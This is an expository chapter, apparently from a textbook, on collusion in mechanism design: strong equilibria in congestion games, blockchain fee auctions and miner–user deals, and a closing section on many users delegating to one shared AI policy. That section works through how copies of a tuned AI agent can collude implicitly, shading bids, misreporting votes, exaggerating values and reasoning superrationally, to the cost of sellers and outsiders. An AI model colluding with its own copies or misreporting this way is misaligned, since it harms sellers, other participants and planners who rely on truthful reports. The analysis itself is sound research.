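If all three drivers take their short routes, each has a delay of 2. If all take their long routes, every A stretch has two drivers and every B stretch has one, so each driver's delay is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. If driver 1 alone switched to the short route, A1 would have three drivers and B1 two, so driver 1's delay would still be 5. The long routes are therefore a Nash equilibrium, but not a strong one, because all three drivers would gain by switching together.

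Coordination among drivers does not always lower their total cost. Suppose two drivers use a main road whose cost to each driver equals the number of users, so each has a cost of 2. Only the first driver has an alternative, a side road that costs 2. Moving there would lower the total from 4 to 3, but only the second driver would benefit. The first has no reason to move without a side payment, so sharing the main road is a strong equilibrium.

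Chien and Sinclair (2009), in *Strong and Pareto Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, make this comparison for congestion games more generally. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria*, report that researchers have found strong equilibria in congestion games can be significantly less inefficient than ordinary ones. But they also prove that finding or even recognising a strong equilibrium is computationally hard in several classes of these games, so players willing to coordinate may not know how to reach one.

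### When coordination makes things worse

A group can also break up a good equilibrium. Four households could share a cable that costs 12.4, paying 3.1 each. Adam has an alternative that costs 12, and Bea has one that costs 6. Carl and Dina have the same alternative, which costs 6 in total whether one or both of them use it. No household would leave the shared cable on its own.

But Carl and Dina can leave together and pay 3 each instead of 3.1. Adam and Bea would then have to pay 6.2 each, so Bea switches to her own cable for 6. Adam would then have to pay the whole 12.4, so he switches to his alternative for 12. Carl and Dina's move saves them 0.1 each but raises the total cost from 12.4 to 24.

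Epstein and colleagues give an example, for any number of players n, in which the cheapest network is a Nash equilibrium but the only strong equilibrium costs more by a factor of order log n. Comparing the best Nash equilibrium with the best strong one reveals this harm from coordination. The strong price of anarchy does not, because it considers only the worst equilibrium of each kind.

Side payments would solve the four households' problem, since Adam and Bea could easily pay the other two to stay. In other games, sharing costs within a group causes harm. *The effect of collusion in congestion games* (Hayrapetyan, Tardos and Wexler, 2006) introduced the price of collusion to study fixed coalitions that minimise their members' joint cost.

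Suppose two rival firms each send a van across a river. The first van must use a tunnel, while the second can use the tunnel or a bridge. A van alone in the tunnel faces no delay, but if both use it, each is delayed by 10 minutes. The bridge carries 100 commuters who have no other route. They face no delay by themselves, but one more vehicle delays everyone on the bridge by 15 minutes.

| | Second van's delay | First van's delay | Commuters' total delay | Total |
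|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vans in the tunnel | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Second van on the bridge | 15 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,515 |

While the firms are separate, the second van takes the tunnel. If they merge, they send it over the bridge, because that cuts their joint delay from 20 minutes to 15. The change adds 1,500 minutes to the commuters' combined delay. The price of collusion is 1,515/20, or about 76, and it rises without limit as the number of commuters grows. Andelman and colleagues likewise report that it can be arbitrarily high. Having both vans in the tunnel is a strong equilibrium of the original game, because the second van's owner would lose by taking the bridge. Someone who studied only strong equilibria would therefore miss the danger of a merger.

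### Games without a strong equilibrium

The main objection to the strong price of anarchy is that many games have no strong equilibrium, which leaves the measure undefined. Epstein and colleagues show that this can happen even when two players share costs equally. In their example, player 1 needs line C and either line E or both A and B. Player 2 needs line B and either line F or both C and D. B and C cost 3 each, E and F cost 2 each, and A and D cost 1 each.

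In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 uses E and C, player 2 uses B and F, and each pays 5. If both use B and C, they split these costs, and each pays 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4. But player 1 could then return to E and pay 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, and player 2 has a similar incentive to deviate, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

When players divide costs freely, larger groups can undermine each other's agreements. Suppose a cable for all three players costs 3, and any two can connect through another that costs 1.9. If all three share the first cable, some pair pays at least 2 in total and will leave. If the third player then buys a separate connection for 1.9, the three pay 3.8 in total, and everyone who pays could pay less by sharing the first cable again. *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (2010) connects such cycles to the *core*, which in cooperative game theory is the set of cost divisions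 where no group could do better on its own.

The network-building game has no strong equilibrium if α is between 1 and 2 and there are at least five players. In a star with α = 1.5, for instance, three outer players can each buy one link to form a triangle. Each pays 1.5 and reduces their total distance by 2.

The existence theorem for scheduling fails if groups can randomise. Suppose there are three equal jobs and two identical machines, and two of the jobs share a machine. If each of those two independently stays with probability 3/4 and moves otherwise, the expected load for each falls from 2 to 1.875. Andelman and colleagues prove that with at least five identical machines and more than three equal jobs per machine on average, no strong equilibrium exists when groups can randomise, even if the equilibrium itself may be random.

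One reply is to use the measure only where strong equilibria exist. Epstein and colleagues show that one always exists in their games if all players connect the same two points, because they can share the cheapest path. For players with different endpoints, they identify network shapes that guarantee one whatever the links cost. Holzman and Law-Yone showed in 1997 that every pure Nash equilibrium is strong if each player uses a single resource and resources only become less attractive as more players use them.

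Limiting which groups can form can also restore stability. In *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020) study players who are divided into known groups and who each want the least crowded resource available to them. They prove that some outcome is stable against deviations by each individual, each known group and all players together, even when a deviating group includes members who neither gain nor lose. In the example with three equal jobs, the designer could put the two members of a known pair on different machines. A stable outcome is also guaranteed if groups share the objective of the system as a whole, as *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) notes, because no group then wants to leave an optimal outcome.

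Andelman and colleagues think that their bound of 2 for two unrelated machines also holds for coalition-proof Nash equilibria, a weaker concept in which equilibria need to withstand only self-enforcing deviations.

### Coalitional smoothness

*Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2013) gives a condition that provides guarantees even when play never reaches a stable outcome. The condition generalises the proof for shared cables, which considers players dropping out of a joint move one by one.

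Suppose players earn payoffs, and call the sum of these payoffs *welfare*. Let s be any strategy profile and s* a fixed one that serves as a target, and put the players in any order. For each player, calculate the payoff they would get if they and everyone after them switched to s* while everyone before them kept to s. The game is *(λ, μ)-coalitionally smooth* if, for some s*, every profile s and every order, these payoffs add up to at least

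λ × (highest possible welfare) − μ × (welfare of s).

If s is a strong equilibrium, we can choose the order as in the cable proof, so that each player earns at least as much in s as in this calculation. The welfare of s is therefore at least the amount in the formula, which rearranges to at least λ/(1 + μ) times the highest possible welfare. For games with costs, the corresponding bound on the strong price of anarchy is λ/(1 − μ), with μ below 1. The cable game has λ = Hₙ and μ = 0, so the bound is again Hₙ.

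Both parameters equal 1 if a player's participation never lowers welfare and each player earns at least what their participation adds to it. Every strong equilibrium then achieves at least half of the highest possible welfare, while a Nash equilibrium may achieve only 1/n of it.

To cover games without a strong equilibrium, Bachrach and colleagues let random groups keep revising their choices. Each round randomly selects a group size k, with probability proportional to 1/k, and then a group of that size. The group adopts the joint strategy that maximises its members' total payoff, given what everyone else is doing.

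These odds make the average over groups correspond to an average over orders of the players, divided by Hₙ. If welfare is W before a round, expected welfare afterwards is therefore at least

(λ × highest possible welfare − μ × W)/Hₙ.

In the long run, average welfare is the same before and after a round, so it is at least λ/(Hₙ + μ) of the highest possible. With ten players and λ = μ = 1, this guarantees about 25%, compared with 50% in a strong equilibrium. The theorem assumes that payoffs are never negative and that members can compensate one another. Bachrach and colleagues do not prove a similar result for games with costs.

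## Can a blockchain fee auction resist deals between miners and users?

In the auctions discussed so far, bidders colluded against a seller who followed the rules. On a blockchain the auctioneer can cheat too, alone or together with bidders.

A *blockchain* is a public record of transactions, such as payments in Bitcoin or Ethereum, that many computers maintain without a central operator. New transactions go into *blocks* of limited size, and users bid for places in the next one. A *miner* chooses which transactions go into each block. (Ethereum has replaced miners with "stakers", who play the same role here.) The *transaction fee mechanism* determines whose transactions go through, what users pay and how much of that the miner receives.

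The blockchain's software enforces the payments, but the miner controls which bids the software receives, and can leave out real bids or add fake ones. The miner can also make private deals with users, and *smart contracts*, programs that run on the blockchain, can make those deals binding. The software can *burn* part of a payment, which ordinary auctioneers rarely do. Burning destroys the money so that nobody receives it.

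Roughgarden (2021), in *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, set out three goals:

- *User incentive compatibility* is strategy-proofness for users, assuming that the miner follows the rules.
- *Miner incentive compatibility* means that the miner cannot gain by leaving out bids or adding fake ones.
- *Off-chain-agreement-proofness* concerns deals among the miner and all the users. There must be some bidding rule that each user can follow independently and that gives the whole group the highest total payoff it could reach by any deal.

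In *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, Chung and Shi (2021) proposed a stricter standard for resisting collusion. A mechanism is *c-side-contract-proof* if the miner and up to c users cannot raise their joint payoff by departing from honest play. Both standards consider the colluders' joint payoff because they allow side payments.

### One block, three auctions

Suppose a block has room for three transactions, and four users value a place at 10, 8, 4 and 3.

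Bitcoin uses a first-price auction, in which the three highest bidders get places and pay their bids to the miner. If everyone bids their value, the miner earns 22. But the user with value 10 could bid 3.1, still get a place and save 6.9, so the auction is not user incentive compatible. It meets the other goals. The miner already wants to include the highest bids, and a fake bid only takes up space. When the miner colludes with some users, their payments stay within the group, so the group's payoff is the value of its own transactions in the block plus the bids of any outsiders included. Including the three highest values already maximises this sum.

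In a second-price version that Chung and Shi describe, the block contains the three highest bids, but only the top two transactions go through, and each pays the third bid. Users have no reason to misstate their values. If the third bid is 4, the winners pay 4 each and the miner receives 8. The miner can raise this to almost 16 by replacing the third bid with a fake one just below 8, which costs nothing because it does not go through. The user with value 4 could also raise their bid to just below 8 in return for a share of the extra revenue. Both tricks only take money from the winners. The miner and all the users together cannot gain, because the two most valuable transactions already go through and the software burns nothing.

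Ethereum now uses EIP-1559. The protocol sets a *base fee* for each block, which rises after unusually full blocks and falls after unusually empty ones. Everyone whose transaction is in the block pays the base fee, and the protocol burns it. Users may add a tip for the miner.

If the base fee is 5, only the users with values 10 and 8 want a place. There is room for both, so neither needs to tip (ignoring the miner's small cost of including them). The miner cannot profit from a fake transaction, because it would cost 5. A coalition would also lose by including the user with value 4, because it would have to burn 5 for a transaction worth 4. The mechanism therefore meets every goal, including side-contract-proofness for any number of users. This result depends on burning the base fee. If the miner received it instead, the miner could secretly refund it to the user with value 4, and the two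 could share a gain of 4.

If the base fee is only 2, all four users want the three places and compete through tips. EIP-1559 then works like a first-price auction with a minimum bid. The user with value 10 could tip up to 8 but needs to tip only slightly more than 1 to outbid the user with value 3. Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024) found in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that about 2.3% of Ethereum's blocks were full in early 2024.

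*Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (2020), an earlier report by Roughgarden, describes a *tipless mechanism* that fixes the tip in advance. Users then have no reason to misreport even when the block is crowded, but the miner has no reason to favour the most valuable transactions. If the miner leaves out a user who values inclusion at 8 and includes one who values it at 3, the excluded user can offer the miner a private payment to be included instead.

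| | Users bid honestly | Miner follows the rules | Resists deals with one user | Resists deals with all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Second-price | yes | no | no | yes |
| EIP-1559, enough room | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| EIP-1559, crowded | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tipless, crowded | yes | yes | no | no |

### Why the miner must earn nothing

Chung and Shi proved that no better design can fill the gaps in this table when block space is limited. Under that limit, a mechanism that is user incentive compatible and resists deals between the miner and a single user can never confirm any transaction, even if the mechanism is randomized.

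They first show that such a mechanism must pay the miner nothing, whatever the block size. If the mechanism uses no randomness, each winner again pays a threshold price, the lowest bid that would still have won.

1. If a user changes their bid without crossing the threshold, their own payoff stays the same. The miner's revenue must stay the same too, or the miner could pay the user to make the change.
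2. Crossing the threshold cannot change the miner's revenue either. Suppose the threshold is 5 and the miner earns 1 more when the user gets in. A user with a value of 4.99 could bid above 5 and lose only 0.01, so the pair would gain 0.99. If the miner earned more when the user stayed out, a user with a value of 5.01 could bid too low on purpose.
3. No single bid therefore affects the miner's revenue. Lower all the bids to zero one at a time. Nobody pays more than they bid, so the revenue at the end is zero, and it must have been zero at the start.

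For mechanisms that use chance, Chung and Shi treat the miner and one user as a single bidder who pays the user's price minus the miner's revenue. The mechanism must give neither this pair nor the user alone a reason to lie. For given chances of winning, only one average price is strategy-proof, so the pair's price must equal the user's price and the miner's revenue must be zero.

Now suppose space is limited and the mechanism sometimes gives a place to a user who bids 5. Add more users with a value of 6 than the block can hold, so that at least one misses out. The miner can ignore the other newcomers and let that user take over the bid of 5. The user then gets the place for at most 5 and gains at least 1, while the miner earns nothing either way. The pair profits from the deal, so the mechanism fails.

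The revenue argument also explains why EIP-1559 has to burn the whole base fee, even when blocks have plenty of room. Miners still receive a fixed reward for each block, which does not affect these incentives.

### Deals with some users and deals with everyone

The Chung-Shi theorem did not settle whether a mechanism could meet Roughgarden's weaker standard, which depends only on the total payoff of the miner and all the users. Gafni and Yaish (2024) illustrate the difference between the two standards in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms* with an auction in which the highest bidder wins a single place and pays the miner the third-highest bid. The users' values are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, so honest bidding gives the miner 1/4 and the second user nothing. If the second user bids 2, they win and still pay 1/4. This raises the joint payoff of the miner and the second user from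 1/4 to 1/2, but only because the second user has taken the place from the user who values it most. The miner and all three users cannot gain as a group, because honest bidding already gives the place to that user without burning any money.

Gafni and Yaish show that, for a block with one place, a deterministic mechanism resists deals that include everyone exactly when it gives the place to the highest bidder whenever that bid exceeds some fixed amount r, and burns exactly r. Users will bid honestly only if the winner pays the second-highest bid, or r if that is higher. But to keep the miner from adding fake bids, the price may depend only on the winner's own bid. None of these mechanisms can meet both conditions unless it never awards the place.

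Chung and colleagues gave the first proof for randomised mechanisms and blocks of any limited size. They assume that the mechanism asks users to bid their true values. The main idea is clearest under *global side-contract-proofness*, which requires honest bidding itself to maximise the total payoff of the miner and all the users. Suppose the block has k places:

1. Let k users have a value of 10 and one user a lower value. The lowest bidder can never get a place, because some user with a value of 10 would then miss out, and the group would gain by letting that user take over the bid.
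2. The miner could replace the losing bid with a different losing bid at no cost. The miner's revenue therefore cannot depend on it, and neither can the group's total payoff. This leaves the users' total payoff unchanged as well.
3. Let the losing bid be 9.99. A user with a value of 10 who bid less than that would have no chance of a place, so strategy-proofness implies that honest winners pay at least 9.99 on average. The losing bid can be as close to 10 as we like, so the users' total payoff must be zero.
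4. Similar steps show that a user who bids alone must also end up with a payoff of zero, whatever their value. But if the mechanism ever lets anyone in, a lone user with a high enough value must have some chance of a place. That user could bid less than their value, pay at most that bid and come out ahead.

The full theorem covers off-chain-agreement-proofness, which lets the group use a bidding rule other than bidding true values. A mechanism not designed for truthful bids can therefore meet this condition through a bidding rule that users acting alone would not follow. In an example that Chung and colleagues call contrived, places are free. If any bids are below 1, only those bids are eligible, and winners are chosen at random if there are too many. If all bids are at least 1, the highest bids win. A user acting alone does best to bid below 1. But if everyone bids 1 plus their value, the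 places go to those who value them most, so no deal can do better.

Gafni and Yaish had studied how efficient randomised mechanisms for one place could be. In a mechanism that meets all three goals, there is some value at which a lone user and the miner together get at most 84.2% of what the place is worth. Gafni (2025) says in *A Small Collusion is All You Need* that this limit still matters when the colluders do not know the result of the random draw. In Chung and colleagues' proof, the miner can simulate the draw and then decide which deal to make.

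Gafni shows that if a mechanism breaks ties consistently and the miner can profit from a deal with any number of users, the miner can also profit from a deal with at most two. This answers a practical objection to all these results, which is that Ethereum produces a block every 12 seconds, leaving little time to organise a large deal. To prove the result, Gafni splits the large deal into steps in which only one user changes their bid, and shows that at least one step must be profitable for the group. That step might still not be profitable for any pair, because the user who changes their bid might lose 10 while three others gain 4 each. But if the bid changes gradually, at some small step that user loses very little and one of the others gains more.

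### Ways round the impossibility

Chung and Shi suggest accounting for the delayed cost that cheating can have. In Bitcoin, users cannot withdraw a bid, so a fake bid that fails in one block may succeed in a later one and cost its sender money. Their *burning second-price auction* relies on this delayed cost. In the block with bids of 10, 8 and 4, the top two pay 4 each, but the miner receives only 4 and the protocol burns the rest. A fake bid just below 8 would raise the miner's revenue by almost 4 but could later cost almost 8. To resist deals with more users, the auction has to leave more of the block unused. Even if cheaters always pay the full delayed cost, resisting deals with ten users means confirming only 10 randomly chosen candidates out of every 100.

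Another option is to require only that honesty be best on average, given what users believe about one another's values. The first-price auction can be adapted to meet this requirement. Suppose two users compete for one place, and each believes the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. In equilibrium each bids half their value, so users can instead report their values and let the mechanism halve them. Gafni and Yaish showed in earlier work that a mechanism of this kind also meets the miner's goal and resists deals that include everyone. But a user with a value of 8 who learns that the other reported 2 would do better to report 2.1, and on many blockchains the bids are public before the miner chooses.

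Cryptography can hide the bids. In *What Can Cryptography Do For Decentralized Mechanism Design?*, Shi, Chung and Wu (2022) have a group of miners run the auction using *multi-party computation*, which calculates a result without revealing the inputs. The miners must submit any fake bids before they see the real ones, and they cannot choose the winners afterwards. When block space is limited, some mechanism can then be incentive compatible for users and miners and resist deals between miners and one user. But the miners' revenue must still be zero, and deals with two users remain a problem even if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average.

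A second user matters because one user can withdraw to improve the other's chance of winning. Suppose the protocol offers three places at a burned price of 5 and draws the winners at random from four willing users. One user values a place at 5.1 and another values it at 10. If the first withdraws, they lose a 3/4 chance of gaining 0.1, which is worth 0.075. The second user's chance rises from 3/4 to 1, which is worth 1.25, so both gain if the second pays the first between 0.075 and 1.25 to withdraw.

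Shi and colleagues also consider mechanisms that tolerate gains from cheating of up to a small amount ε. With unlimited space, the protocol can then charge everyone a price of ε/c and give the payments to the miner. A deal can bring in up to c users who value a place at less than the price, but the group gains at most ε/c from each. With only k places, however, the total payoff of everyone involved cannot exceed an amount of order k³ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, no matter how valuable the transactions are.

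### Threats instead of deals

A miner can also exploit users without making a deal that benefits them. Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2024), in *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, point out that under EIP-1559 a miner could threaten to exclude anyone who does not pay a private entry fee. Suppose the base fee is 5 and users' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. If users believe the threat, the quarter of them who value a place at 7.5 or more will pay an entry fee of 2.5. The miner then earns an average of 0.625 per user, compared with nothing for following the rules. The earlier goals do not rule this out, because the fee only moves money from users to the miner.

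Ganesh and colleagues therefore add the goal of *off-chain influence-proofness*, which means that the miner cannot earn more by running a separate private auction. A second-price auction with encrypted bids meets this goal if the miner may openly set a minimum price before anyone decrypts the bids. The miner can then choose the most profitable minimum price within the official auction, so it gains nothing from threats.

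Resisting private auctions weakens protection against collusion. Ganesh and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited space, no useful mechanism can be incentive compatible for users and the miner, resist private auctions, and resist deals between the miner and a user who trust each other. The conflict follows naturally from Chung and Shi's result that protection against such deals requires the miner to earn nothing under the rules. A miner who earns nothing has a strong incentive to try threats.

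Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg (2025), in *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, looked for mechanisms that resist private auctions without encryption. Among mechanisms that do not use chance, only posted prices qualify, with a burned share that depends on the price and on how users' values are distributed. In the example above, the protocol could charge 5 and give all of it to the miner. The miner then earns 2.5 per user on average, and no threat would earn more. But because the protocol no longer burns the price, secret refunds become profitable again.

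These posted-price mechanisms need unlimited space, and the protocol must get the distribution of values from a source other than the miner. Randomised mechanisms can work with limited space if the values have a known upper limit, although the 2025 paper describes its construction as complex and probably impractical. Under the same conditions, the same techniques yield randomised mechanisms that resist deals including everyone and still pay the miner.

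### Protecting the users outside the deal

Zhang, Park and Wu (2026), in *Beyond Incentive Compatibility*, accept that some deals will be profitable and try to protect everybody else. Their *rational-harm proofness* requires that nobody can hurt an honest participant without also losing something. A second-price auction fails this test because a losing bidder can raise the winner's price without losing anything.

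Zhang and colleagues prove that when a single miner assembles the block, a fee auction can have any three of these properties but not all four: incentive compatibility for users, incentive compatibility for the miner, positive revenue for the miner, and protection of outsiders from deals between the miner and one user. The main obstacle is that the miner can leave out an honest bid without losing anything.

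If a committee of miners runs the auction and most of them are honest, all four properties can hold. The protocol posts a price, draws the winners at random from everyone willing to pay it, and gives the miners a fixed total payment if anyone wins. Deals can still be profitable. Suppose the price is 5, the miners' total payment is 1, and no user values a place at 5 or more. Colluding miners who receive 40% of the payment could persuade a user who values a place at 4.8 to buy one. The user would lose 0.2 and the colluding miners would gain 0.4, but no honest user would be worse off.

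The random draw is necessary. Without one, a mechanism that gives users no reason to bid dishonestly and stops them from harming one another at no loss to themselves cannot admit anyone when there are more bids than places. Bids can be public, but the design needs public randomness that nobody can bias, drawn after bidding closes, and a way to stop miners from leaving out bids. For the latter, Zhang and colleagues point to FOCIL, a proposal for a committee to list transactions that the block must include.

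## Which guarantees survive when many participants run one AI policy?

Members of a bidding ring or voting pact have to find one another and make a deal. People who delegate their decisions to the same AI system may end up coordinated without doing either. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, December 2026) reports that OpenAI's Dots agents, which can make purchases for their users, were previously offered on a $100 monthly plan and are now available on a $20 one. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026). Advertisers also delegate their bidding. *A Cooperative-Competitive Multi-Agent Framework for Auto-bidding in Online Advertising* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes bidding software for millions of advertisers on Alibaba's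 platform and proposes grouping all advertisers with the same goal, such as clicks or purchases, under one learning agent.

A *shared policy* is one decision rule, such as one AI model with one prompt, that determines the reports of many participants. Each participant has a *copy* of the policy, which maps that participant's type to a report. Unless stated otherwise, a copy has no access to other participants' types.

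### What does the policy maximise?

Suppose each copy looks for the best report for its own user and treats all other reports as fixed, including those of the other copies. Under a strategy-proof mechanism, honest reporting is then a best choice for every copy, just as it is for people, however many copies there are.

Suppose a developer adjusts the policy to maximize its users' average payoff, for instance by training it on all their results together. Each adjustment changes every copy's report at once, so strategy-proofness, which holds the other reports fixed, gives no guarantee. Such a *tuned policy* acts like a group that made its agreement before any member knew their own type. The agreement may leave a user worse off at one type profile but better off by a larger amount at another, so everyone can gain on average without any payments. Group strategy-proofness, weak or strong, applies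 to one profile at a time and therefore doesn't rule out these gains.

Each copy might also serve only its own user but expect the other copies to choose as it does. This can lead to the same reports as tuning, but only under further assumptions, discussed later in this section.

Protection against side payments carries over to tuned policies. If no joint lie can raise a group's total payoff at any profile, no policy can raise the average of those totals. This condition is sufficient, but the examples below show that it is not necessary. The calculations for these examples are original unless the text credits a source.

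### Two copies at a second-price auction

Two users bid through copies of one policy, and a third bidder is honest. All three values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Each copy bids *a* times its user's value, where *a* is at most 1.

Let M be the higher of the two users' values, m the lower and w the outsider's. One of the copies wins if w is below aM, and it pays am or w, whichever is higher. Averaged over w, the users' joint payoff is

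aM² − a²M²/2 − a²m²/2.

The average of M² is 1/2 and that of m² is 1/6, so the joint payoff is

a/2 − a²/3.

This is highest at a = 3/4, where it is 3/16, compared with 1/6 under honest bidding.

Suppose the users' values are 0.8 and 0.6 and the outsider's is 0.3. Lower bids from the users cut the winner's price from 0.6 to 0.45. If the users' values are instead 0.8 and 0.4 and the outsider's is 0.7, lower bids make the first user lose an item that they would have won by bidding honestly, for a profit of 0.1. On average, the savings outweigh the lost purchases.

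| Average amount | Honest copies | Copies bid 3/4 of value |
|---|---|---|
| Two users' joint payoff | 1/6 | 3/16 |
| Outsider's payoff | 1/12 | 9/64 |
| Seller's revenue | 1/2 | 13/32 |
| Total | 3/4 | 47/64 |

The outsider gains more than the two users combined. The total falls because the outsider sometimes wins an item that one of the users values more.

The auction is weakly group strategy-proof because only the winner can gain at any one profile. But each user is equally likely to benefit from the other's low bid, so both can gain on average, and weak group strategy-proofness is not enough to keep a tuned policy bidding truthfully.

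Without communication, the best common policy is to bid the square of the user's value rather than a fixed fraction of it. Suppose a copy whose user has value v raises its bid slightly above b. With probability v, the other user's value is lower, and the copy gains v − b if the outsider's bid falls between b and the new bid. With probability 1 − v, the other copy bids more, and the increase raises the price that copy pays if the outsider bids less than b. The two effects balance when v(v − b) = (1 − v)b, which gives b = v². A copy then bids 0.25 for a user with value 0.5 and 0.81 for a user with value 0.9. The joint payoff is 1/5.

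If the copies can compare values, the one with the higher value can bid that value while the other bids zero. This raises the joint payoff to 1/4. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement for an agency that bids for several similar advertisers in repeated second-price auctions. The advertisers want as much total value as possible without paying more than that value in total, so their software tends to bid more than each ad slot is worth.

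Let v₁ and v₂ be the two highest client values and d the best outside bid. Guan and colleagues' condition is that

Δ = average of [max(v₂ − d, 0) − max(d − v₁, 0)]

is not negative. The first term is what the clients save by not bidding against one another. The second is the most they can lose when the remaining client overbids and wins at a price above v₁. If the condition holds, N clients in T auctions each gain at least TΔ/N in payoff on average. If it fails, some overbidding software leaves every client worse off than bidding separately. With uniform values and one outsider, Δ is exactly zero for two clients and 1/6 for four. When clients differ from one another, Guan and colleagues show under slightly stronger conditions that the group gains in total, but they cannot guarantee that every client does.

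An agency can also protect clients individually. The bidding algorithms in *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) leave every client with more than it could get by bidding independently.

Training alone can produce low bids. Wen and colleagues trained two simulated bidders with limited budgets, first rewarding each for the value it won itself and then rewarding both for the total. When budgets were ample, rewarding the total raised the value won from 56–58 to 64 but cut the platform's revenue from 69–85 to 26–30, depending on how the budget was split. The bidders had learned to bid low and save their budgets. Wen and colleagues then added agents that learn a minimum bid for each bidder. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search* (2021) instead adds a constraint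 on platform revenue to the training, to stop the bidders from settling on extremely low bids.

### Three copies in a median vote

In an auction, copies of the policy gain at the seller's expense. In a vote where every participant uses the policy, there are no outsiders to bear the loss, and voting dishonestly can make the users better off overall.

Three users choose a point between 0 and 1 by the median rule. Their ideal points are independent and uniformly distributed over this range, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and their ideal point. If the policy reports r(x) for a user with ideal point x, and r increases with x, the outcome is r(m), where m is the median of the true ideal points.

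The point that minimises the total squared distance is the average of the three ideal points. The copies do not know that average, but they can aim at its expected value given m. One user is at m. Another is somewhere below, on average at m/2, and the third is somewhere above, on average at (1 + m)/2. The best policy therefore reports

r(x) = [x + x/2 + (1 + x)/2]/3 = (4x + 1)/6,

which moves each report a third of the way towards the centre.

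If the ideal points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the outcome moves from 0.8 to 0.7 and the total loss falls from 0.50 to 0.41. If they are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the same move raises the total loss from 0.02 to 0.05. On average, a user's loss falls from 1/15 to 11/180, or by about 8%. This is half the improvement users would get if the outcome were always the average of their ideal points.

The median rule is strongly group strategy-proof, since any joint misreport that changes the outcome hurts at least one participant whose misreport was needed to change it. Even this strong property does not ensure that a tuned policy reports preferences truthfully. Every report would fall between 1/6 and 5/6, which would mislead a planner who also wanted to learn what residents prefer.

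The gain is an average over types, and some users would object once they knew their own type. The average loss falls from 0.021 to 0.009 for a user whose ideal point is 1/2, but rises from 0.167 to 0.176 for one whose ideal point is 1.

If losses equal the distance instead of its square, the honest policy is best. The median of three points minimises the total distance to them, so no joint lie can lower the total at any profile. But this argument requires the copies to be the whole electorate. Suppose two outsiders always vote for house numbers 10 and 20, and three copies serve residents at 40, 70 and 90 who don't know in advance which of them will live where. Honest reports put the bus stop at 40, at an average distance of 26.7 from the three residents. If the copy for number 40 reports 70, the stop moves to 70 and the average distance falls to 16.7.

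### Prices, rooms and public projects

A posted price with unlimited supply withstands a tuned policy, just as it withstands side payments, because no user's answer affects another user's terms.

This protection can fail when supply is limited. Suppose a seller offers one item at a price of 5 and draws lots if two users accept. Each user is equally likely to value the item at 6 or 10. If the copies accept whenever the value exceeds the price, the users' joint payoff averages 8 − 5 = 3. If the copies accept only at a value of 10, the item goes unsold a quarter of the time but otherwise yields a payoff of 5, so the average rises to 3.75. No user could gain by refusing a price below their value alone.

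Serial dictatorship is strongly group strategy-proof but fails in a similar way. Two users both prefer room A to room B. Each is equally likely to value A at 10 and B at 0, or A at 6 and B at 5. A tuned policy asks for B on behalf of any user with the weaker preference.

| Average payoff | Honest copies | Tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| First to choose | 8 | 7.5 |
| Second to choose | 2.5 | 5.25 |
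| Average of the two | 5.25 | 6.375 |

Both users expect to gain if they adopt the policy before they know the order and each is equally likely to go first. A user who already knows they will go first is using an agent that works partly for the other user. The example also requires a common scale for the two users' payoffs, and the rankings submitted to the mechanism do not provide one. A developer who averages satisfaction scores has chosen such a scale, which users might not accept.

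The VCG mechanism often rewards joint exaggeration by copies of one policy, though not always. Suppose two users each run a copy and value a project at 10, net of its cost to them, while the other participants' total value is uniformly distributed between −100 and 100. Honest reports give the two users an average joint payoff of 11.5 after any pivotal charges. If each copy reports 20 instead, the project goes ahead more often and the average joint payoff rises to 12.

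When the outsiders' total is uniformly distributed over a wide enough range, the best policy reports the user's own value plus the expected value of all the other copies' users. Three users who value the project at 10 would each report 30. Green and Laffont found the same lie for a group that pools its information, but here expectations replace the values that the copies cannot see. If users' values are independent and average zero, the expected addition is zero, so the best policy is to report truthfully. Exaggeration helps when the users tend to want the same thing, which is likely if an agent mainly attracts one kind of customer.

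### Copies that expect one another to choose alike

Even if a developer cares only about individual users, whether each copy bids honestly in the auction depends on what it assumes about the other copy. The table shows a user's average payoff when values range from 0 to 100 and a "low" bid is 3/4 of the value.

| | Other copy bids low | Other copy bids honestly |
|---|---|---|
| **Own copy bids low** | 9.4 | 7.0 |
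| **Own copy bids honestly** | 10.8 | 8.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Bidding honestly is better for each user whatever the other copy does, but both users do better if both copies bid low. The honest bid is the defecting move, so the seller earns less when the copies cooperate.

Hofstadter (1985) argued that good reasoners in such a situation should cooperate. If they know that they are all rational and all face the same problem, whatever reasoning convinces one will convince the rest. Each should therefore compare only the outcomes in which everyone does the same. He called people *superrational* if they reason this way and count on the others to do so too.

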